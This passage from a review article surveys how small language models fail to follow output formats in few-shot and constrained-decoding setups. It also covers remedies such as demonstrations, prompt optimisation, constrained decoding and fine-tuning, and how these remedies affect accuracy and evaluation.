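Some published figures are impossible. Phi-3 14B supposedly answered 30% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly with letters and no demonstrations, yet none of its outputs was an allowed letter. Llama 3.3 70B supposedly got 53% right with Roman numerals, although only 16.5% of its outputs were allowed labels. For OLMo 2 1B, accepting numbers as well as letters lowered label fidelity from 99.9% to 97.6%, but accepting more labels cannot lower fidelity. These errors make any single figure hard to trust. The rise within the Qwen family is more convincing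 because it also appears in the accuracy scores on both tests.

### A tag with the right code in the wrong place

A medical-coding test also found a large difference between very small models and the rest. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025) gave 33 models the same prompt without demonstrations. The prompt contained one of 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese and a list of search results with possible codes. The model had to put the best code between a pair of answer tags, or leave the tags empty if no code was suitable.

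Llama 3.2 1B followed the format in 1.5% of its answers. Every model with more than 4 billion parameters followed it in at least 93.9%. This is what Llama 3.2 1B wrote for a stroke:

```
<answer selected_code="K90"></answer>
```

K90 is a correct code, but the model put it inside the opening tag instead of between the two tags. The prompt showed the layout with the placeholder "selected_code" where the code belonged, and the model apparently turned the placeholder into a field name. A demonstration with a real code might have prevented this. For deafness, the same model wrote a short article in Portuguese and then put the correct code in the same wrong place.

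The result places a threshold at 4 billion parameters only roughly. Of the 12 larger open models, one had 7 billion parameters and the rest had at least 27 billion. Developers had not disclosed the sizes of the 17 proprietary models. The four models with up to 4 billion parameters ran on a local computer and all the others ran on hosted services, so the two groups also differed in software. Gemma 3 4B did reasonably well on the local computer, which makes a general fault there unlikely. The form-reading test by Barzelay and colleagues suggested a similar boundary, though with exceptions.

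Longer prompts hurt one very small model badly. De Almeida and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B choose codes from lists of 10 to 100 search results. As the list grew, the model's recall fell from 47% to 7%, while its precision, the share of chosen codes that were right, rose from 56% to 61%. Recall here falls when the model gives no answer although the list contains a suitable code, so the model was giving far fewer answers, but they were about as good as before. Over the same range, the full DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion parameters, improved its recall from 88% to 93%. The prompts fitted in the small model's context window, but some of its missing answers may have been deliberate blanks, which the instruction allowed.

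Following the format did not mean doing the task well. Taking the first search result gave an F1 of 0.804, slightly better than Gemma 3 4B's best score of 0.796. GPT-4.5 had the highest score of any model, 0.874.

### Doing the sum inside the answer

The format test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* is closer to ordinary few-shot prompting, because its prompt contained three solved conversations. The model received a list of words, each with a number. In every turn the user named one or more words, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total and write the new total between answer tags. The researchers used Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, with reasoning turned off. An output failed the format check if it lacked the tags or they did not contain a valid whole number.

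The Qwen3 family failed more often than Gemma 3. Qwen3 8B failed more often than the smaller Qwen3 4B, so failures did not decrease steadily with size.

In a typical failure, the model wrote "39 + 51 = 90" inside the tags. A parser that took the last number would have accepted it. The prompt warned in capitals against text outside the tags, and the next sentence asked for the final sum alone. Showing the working inside the tags broke the second instruction but not the first.

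With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 could work out the sum before answering, and format errors became negligible. This suggests that larger models follow the format better partly because the task is easier for them, since a model that can add the numbers in one step does not need to write anything except the total.

Some failures came from a full context window rather than from trouble following instructions. Gemma 3 4B began to break the format in later turns for this reason, and so did Gemma 3 12B in a version with ten words per turn, where its failure rate reached 100%. Anyone who compares models without accounting for the length limit could easily mistake these failures for an inability to follow the format.

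Larger models can still pick up unwanted patterns from the prompt. When some of a model's earlier totals were replaced with wrong ones in the correct format, its later answers became less accurate as the number of errors increased. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but not in the Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on.

### When large models write too much

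Size can also make outputs longer than the task needs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 questions from five tests. The prompts had a plain question-and-answer layout with no request for reasoning. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better than those with up to 10 billion on 48% of the questions, but the small models did better on 7.7% (115 questions), by an average of 28 points.

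Hakim then asked seven models those 115 questions again, with and without a limit on reply length. The limit was 50 words for maths and 10 for reading questions.

| Models | Accuracy, no limit | Accuracy, short replies |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models (2 to 3 billion parameters) | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Four large models (32 to 405 billion parameters) | 40.2% | 66.5% |

On the maths problems from GSM8K, the small models led by 13 points without the limit, and the large models led by 8 with it. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the limit barely changed the gap. When Hakim asked for the answer alone, as many few-shot prompts do, the overall gap shrank to 8 points, but accuracy fell for both groups.

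These figures overstate how much large models suffer from long replies. Hakim selected the questions because large models did badly on them, and chose the four large models partly because they tended to overexplain. The experiment cannot show how a length limit would affect results on the other 92% of questions.

Accuracy also does not show whether a long reply reached the wrong answer or was correct but had the wrong part extracted by the software. Hakim read 100 of the large models' failures and classed 76% of those on GSM8K and 82% on BoolQ as long, faulty reasoning. On the simple science questions from ARC-Easy, the figure was only 43%, which leaves more room for other causes, including extraction errors. Dwivedi and Soni similarly blamed long answers for Llama 3.3 70B's low initial scores on news articles, but their printed code does not fit that explanation.

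### Frontier models in the linguistics olympiad

The strongest proprietary models of mid-2026 could still lose many points because of formatting errors. Sánchez and colleagues tested such models, along with open models of at least 27 billion parameters, on 14 tasks from the 2026 olympiad. Most tasks required a list of answers, one per line, and the software compared each line with the correct answer in the same position. One missing line near the top could make every later answer count as wrong.

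The researchers scored the outputs before and after running a parser that removed features such as Markdown formatting. They had developed the parser on older olympiad problems. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Tasks with the right line format, before | Tasks with the right line format, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.8% | 68.1% | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
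| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 37.3% | 45.0% | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 43.1% | 43.1% | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21.4% | 35.0% | 10 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.5% | 31.5% | 9 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1.3% | 7.9% | 2 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.6% | 14.6% | 12 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained 15 points with the parser, although it had the wrong line format on only one task. If every task counts equally, one task is worth about 7 points, so the parser must also have repaired answers that already had the right number of lines. Gemini 3.6 Flash overtook GPT 5.6 Sol with the parser. There were only 14 tasks, so these differences depend on a few answers.

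The formatting problems of the best models were mostly superficial. Olympiad jury members, who also read the models' explanations, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 79.5 out of 100, enough for a gold medal. Parsing helped GLM 4.7 Flash much less, and the model still had the wrong line format on 11 tasks. Sánchez and colleagues note that the parser could not fix empty answers.

### Size, family and training

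As a rough measure of how much size explains, the rank correlation between size and label fidelity in Lim and Lim's table, with letters and three demonstrations, is 0.96 among the seven Qwen2.5 models. Among all 20 models it is about 0.3, which could easily be chance. Larger models also do better in other comparisons within a family, including Farajidizaji and Raina's wrong-option test and most of the parse-failure rates that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured.

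Models of similar size often differ just as much. With letters and three demonstrations, label fidelity ranged from 14% to 94% among the models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from 25% to 79% among those of 7 to 8 billion, and from 68% to 98% among the three largest.

Differences between model families can have several causes, including the training text, the tokenizer and the instruction tuning. The three releases of Mistral 7B come closest to isolating the effect of training. They have about the same number of parameters, but their label fidelity rose from 25% to 56% and then 66%. Size cannot explain this improvement, but any of the changes between releases could, including different responses to a missing chat template.

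Someone choosing a model for a few-shot prompt can therefore reasonably expect a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters to keep the format better than one of 3 billion. Without testing it, they have much less reason to expect a 70-billion-parameter model from another family to do better than either. The test should use the same labels as the prompt, since Qwen2.5 3B would almost always pass with numbers but fail nine times out of ten with letters.

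## What reduces the failures?

Someone who must use a particular small model can still change the prompt, the decoder (the software that picks each token), the model's weights or how a program reads the output. The table lists the main remedies in that order.

| Where it acts | Remedy | Failures it can remove | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few demonstrations, or clearer wording | Wrong form, if the model can do the task | Copied answers, run-ons |
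| Prompt | Starting the answer for the model | Introductions and code fences before the answer | Text after the answer |
| Decoder | Stop sequence | Run-ons | Anything wrong before the stop |
| Decoder | Constrained decoding | Any form the grammar forbids | Wrong answers in the right form |
| Weights | Fine-tuning | Habits such as explaining or failing to stop | Failures on prompts unlike the training prompts |
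| After generation | Lenient parser, or a second model that extracts the answer | Right answers in the wrong form | Outputs with no answer |

### Demonstrations and wording

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that helps separate the effect of demonstrations on format from their effect on the task itself. Models had to join the last letters of four names, so that "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca" becomes "oyaa". The researchers extracted the answers once with a string search and once with a larger model, Qwen3 32B. The table shows accuracy for instruction-tuned models with reasoning mode turned off.

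| Model | String search, 0 demonstrations | String search, 4 demonstrations | Second model, 0 demonstrations | Second model, 4 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.6% | 55.0% | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 22.4% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1% | 75.5% | 57.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.8% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 73.9% |

The demonstrations only made the two smallest models' answers easier to find, since the gain disappears when the second model reads them. Qwen3 4B still gained 19 points in that case, so the demonstrations probably helped it with the task too. Qwen3.5 2B did worse with one demonstration than with none under both methods.

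Rewording the instruction can matter as much as adding demonstrations. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to label 4,000 news articles without demonstrations. The reply had to be a JSON object with the label, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. They worded the same request in four ways. Depending on the wording, Llama 3 8B produced usable JSON in 95%, 15%, 28% or 96% of replies, while Mistral 7B v0.3 stayed between 96% and 98%. Both models' labels mostly stayed the same across the four wordings.

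Reading the four prompts was not enough to predict which would fail, and the wording that worked worst for Llama worked well for Mistral. A prompt therefore needs to be tested on the model that will run it.

### Letting another model write the prompt

Galeone and colleagues automated this testing in *When Correct Isn't Usable*. With a plain prompt, the three instruction-tuned models they tested, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, solved 77–85% of GSM8K problems but never produced valid JSON. The plain prompt did not ask for JSON, so the 0% JSON rate is a baseline and does not measure how well the models follow instructions.

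AloLab, a prompt optimiser, starts from a short request for JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the small model's outputs, looks for recurring failures and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the version that did best on separate validation problems. The table gives the share of GSM8K replies that were both correct and valid JSON, all from prompts without demonstrations.

| Model | Short request for JSON | Constrained decoding alone | Constrained decoding with a task prompt | Optimised prompt |
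|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |

Gemma's problem was the code fence, which the new prompt prohibited. A person could have written the same rule after reading a few outputs, but a similar rule worked less well in Oliveira's phone game.

The optimiser made a less obvious change for Llama on the harder MATH problems. The original prompt suggested LaTeX notation, whose backslashes break JSON unless the model escapes them. The new prompt told Llama to write fractions as "3/4" and roots as "sqrt(5)" instead of asking it to escape the backslashes. The share of replies that were both correct and valid rose from 8.5% to 39.0%.

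Optimising a prompt for one model and one test took 5,000 to 10,000 calls to the small model and 30 to Claude. After that, the optimised prompts ran about as fast as the plain one, while constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on every request. Prompt optimisation also depends on a capable optimiser. With the weaker Claude 3 Haiku as optimiser, Llama averaged 61.0% over five runs, and three runs stayed below 50%.

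### Chat turns and started answers

Splitting the demonstrations into chat turns puts each answer where an instruction-tuned model normally writes its reply, which should make the pattern easier to follow. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its first Gemma models, warns that the tuned models will very likely produce worse output without their turn markers.

That supports using the markers, but it does not show whether demonstrations should be separate turns or one block inside a single user turn. *CLEVA* (2023), a platform for testing Chinese language models, compared demonstrations joined into one string with demonstrations arranged as a dialogue. The choice made little difference for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but this result may not hold for small models, which are often more sensitive to layout.

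If small models follow their apparent earlier replies as strongly as many of Camassa and Shiller's larger models did, presenting demonstrations as chat turns would make them more likely to copy the format, but also more likely to copy a repeated label. lm-evaluation-harness can present the same demonstrations with or without chat turns, so an evaluator can compare the two layouts on a few hundred cases before choosing.

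Writing the start of the reply for the model is a more direct way to override its usual opening, as Cappelletti and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions. For JSON, the obvious start is an opening brace, which prevents the model from putting a code fence before the object. The model can still add a closing fence or a comment after the object.

Writing the start of a model's reply for it can also change how it reasons. Nguyen and colleagues forced replies to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally raised accuracy on GSM8K and the 2026 AIME, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's AIME accuracy by 6.6 points.

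### How constrained decoding works

A stop sequence acts only once the model has written it. Constrained decoding acts at every token. The developer first describes the permitted outputs in a grammar, which can be a list of labels, a pattern or a JSON schema. Generation then repeats these steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software checks which tokens could continue the text so far into a permitted output.
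3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token from what is left.

For an allowed token *t*, the new probability is therefore

P′(*t*) = P(*t*) / *Z*.

Suppose the grammar for the news prompt permits only the four category names, and the model assigns these hypothetical probabilities after the last "Category:".

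| Next token | Before | Allowed? | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| Article | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| Business | 0.10 | Yes | 0.50 |
| World | 0.06 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Sports | 0.03 | Yes | 0.15 |
| Science | 0.01 | Yes | 0.05 |

Here *Z* is 0.20. Greedy decoding picks "Business", and the grammar then allows only the end token, so the output cannot run on. The output is correctly formatted, but the category is wrong. Without the constraint, the model would have started with "The" and might have continued "The article concerns talks between governments, so I would file it under World".

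As in likelihood scoring, the software returns a label even if the model would otherwise have repeated the prompt. This removes the off-task output but does not make the model any more likely to attempt the question.

Masking one token at a time can also lead to the wrong output. The model might assign "Science" a high probability because "Science fiction" was a likely continuation, and the grammar would then force "/Technology". Methods that correct for this consider whole outputs instead of single tokens, but an exact correction takes too much computation.

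Constrained decoding guarantees the form only of outputs that finish. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of constrained JSON on GSM8K, 88.4% of the replies from Qwen3.5 2B were readable. The rest most likely reached the token limit while the model was still reasoning inside the JSON.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function, apparently without demonstrations. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that matched the schema from 79–100%, depending on the model, to 100% for every model.

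The constraint also corrected some wrong values, such as a price that Qwen3 0.6B had written as the text "4.98" where the schema required a number. But when a request needed both a web search and an email, the same model called only the search, with or without the constraint. This was valid because the schema required at least one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under one of the two constraint programs, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

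Chavan also measured much less overhead than Galeone and colleagues did. The program XGrammar prepared each schema in 4–8 milliseconds and slowed most models by 2–4%. Another program, Outlines, took 2–5 seconds per schema on average and slowed four of the five models by 9–13%. The method therefore need not slow models several-fold.

### Do format constraints make the answers worse?

Researchers disagree about this, partly because they use different prompts and count different things as correct.

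In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) makes the strongest case that enforcing a schema harms very small models. Ray tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short puzzles, such as two-step sums. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field, instead of just asking for JSON, raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

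However, the share of outputs that were both right and valid fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. Most of the right answers lost under the constraint had been in malformed JSON that a program could not have used. On the sums, 32.2% of the unconstrained outputs had the right answer, but only 3.3% were both right and valid, compared with 5.3% under the constraint. The malformed outputs may have contained working that the schema left no room for. The effect varied by model, and SmolLM2 1.7B became more accurate under the constraint.

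A second experiment looks worse for constraints. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All its outputs were valid with or without software enforcing the schema, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking alone can hardly explain this. With greedy decoding, the constraint would not change an output that already fits the grammar, because every token in it was allowed. Something else probably differed. It may have been the prompt or the sampling settings, or the grammar may have been stricter than the schema, for example by fixing the order of the fields. The model must also have received instructions beyond the printed prompt, because that prompt does not name the required fields and the unconstrained model always got them right.

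Nguyen and colleagues argue the opposite case and turn the point about masking into a proof. If the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same, and the correct answer *y* is among the permitted outputs, then

P′(*y*) = P(*y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ) ≥ P(*y*),

where each *Z* is the sum of the allowed probabilities at one token of *y*. No *Z* exceeds 1, so dividing by them cannot lower the probability. In the news example, the probability of "World" rises from 0.06 to 0.30.

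Their experiments used the same prompt throughout, with no demonstrations. The table shows GSM8K accuracy. In the first two columns, the model reasoned inside a JSON field. In the last, it reasoned freely, and the constraint applied only to a short JSON answer at the end. The constraints also limited the answer to a non-negative whole number.

| Model | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Free reasoning, then enforced JSON |
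|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.6% | 63.4% | 75.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.7% | 77.1% | 82.8% |

Gemma's 86.7% is far above the 15.3% that Galeone and colleagues got from the same model on the same test. In their constrained runs, the grammar forced the model to write JSON, but the prompt did not include an instruction to do so. Over half of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates. The low scores therefore seem to result more from this mismatch between prompt and grammar than from constraints in general.

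The proof has a narrow scope, though. It counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, and the experiments likewise counted JSON inside a code fence as a failure. Under that rule, a constraint can do little to lower the score. The proof also assumes the reasoning stays the same, so it does not cover a constraint that changes or prevents the reasoning.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open instruction-tuned models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, science and logic. The prompts contained a grammar, a few demonstrations or both. Enforcing the format in the decoder raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Correct answers counted in any form, with a model judging the maths. Averaged over tasks and formats, accuracy was 61.5% with free answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it.

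The paper concludes that the request for a format causes most of the damage and the decoder adds little more. This is true on average, but the results for small models writing JSON on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, are less reassuring.

| Model | Accuracy, free answer | Change, JSON requested | Change, JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | −9.1 points | −15.6 points |
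| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 points | −9.8 points |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | −11.9 points | −22.8 points |

Enforcement lowered these models' scores by another 4 to 11 points. The two studies can both be right, because a constraint can make many unreadable answers readable while making some answers worse. Enforcement therefore helps when a program would reject malformed output, but hurts when a researcher could have read the malformed answers anyway.

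The size of the loss probably depends on how difficult the problem is. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked closed models for a detailed JSON solution, without decoder constraints. Format made no significant difference on GSM8K. On the hardest MATH problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. Haiku scored 80.7% when asked for the same detail in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of its fall. Many of Haiku's JSON answers ran out of tokens, but GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted with a larger token limit. Small open models reach their limits on much easier problems, so they may lose accuracy at lower difficulty.

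The two sides largely agree that the model should reason first and apply the format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had each model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. The second call roughly doubles the tokens. Nguyen and colleagues instead switched the constraint on partway through a single reply, which added fewer than 15 tokens. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% with this method, compared with 2.0% when JSON was enforced throughout.

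The dispute hardly matters for a simple label. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the output of four Qwen models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters to "Positive" or "Negative" on film reviews. The models already followed the format, and no score changed by more than 0.2 points.

### Fine-tuning

Tuning on examples that end in the right place can teach a model to stop, as Erfanian and colleagues found with code. Tuning can also suit a model to one kind of output. NuExtract 2B, a model tuned for extracting data, avoided the schema echoes that Barzelay and colleagues saw in other models of its size.

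A separate choice is whether to include demonstrations in the training prompts. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters to name the relation between two entities in a sentence, such as a person and a birthplace. Each run used up to 200,000 examples, with either zero or two demonstrations in every prompt. The table shows average F1, excluding two runs that failed badly.

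| Models | Tuned with 0, tested with 0 | Tuned with 2, tested with 0 | Tuned with 2, tested with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 and 500 million parameters | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Models tuned with demonstrations came to depend on them. Removing the demonstrations at test time lowered the smallest models' performance by 0.41, far more than the 0.13 advantage they had with demonstrations over models tuned and tested without any. The study does not include models tuned without demonstrations and tested with two, so it does not show whether demonstrations would also help those models.

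Both failed runs used no demonstrations. SmolLM3 3B wrote reasoning markers where the label should have been and scored zero. Qwen2.5 3B used labels from the wrong dataset and scored 0.28. The corresponding runs with two demonstrations did not have these problems, but they differed in both tuning and prompt, so either could be the reason.

Listing the allowed labels in the prompt left the tuned models' share of valid labels almost unchanged, at about 88%, and lowered their F1 by 3 points on average. Long and colleagues had found such lists useful for models without task-specific tuning. The tuned models had presumably already learned the labels.

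With enough labelled data, tuning a small model can help more than using a larger one. Qwen2.5 0.5B, tuned and tested with two demonstrations, averaged 0.83 on seven general tests, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 without demonstrations. Tuning a model of that size took about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Repairing a product and measuring a model

Lenient parsers and models that extract answers are sensible in a product. In an evaluation, the extracting model needs checking because it may solve the problem itself. For example, if a smaller model listed four letters correctly but joined them wrongly, Qwen3 32B could easily join them correctly.

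Constraints can improve a score in the same way. On the last-letter task, Nguyen and colleagues also required the answer to have exactly four letters. In one case the model's reasoning listed "o, y, a, a" but its answer was "oya", and the constraint forced it to add the missing letter. When the model reasoned freely first, this requirement raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%. It makes sense to use such a constraint in a product when the answer's length is known, but reporting 71.0% as the model's own ability would credit the model with a check that the software performed.

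A constraint also removes the evidence of failure. In the news example, the log would contain a valid label even though the model had put 80% of its probability on something else. In Ray's puzzles, every output passed the format check under the schema, so a developer who monitored only validity would have seen an improvement, even though the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

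An evaluator can keep this evidence by running the model without the constraint on a sample of the same prompts and recording the parse-failure rate. If that takes too much compute, the decoder could save *Z* for the first token of each answer, which gives the same check as summing the probabilities of the allowed options in likelihood scoring.
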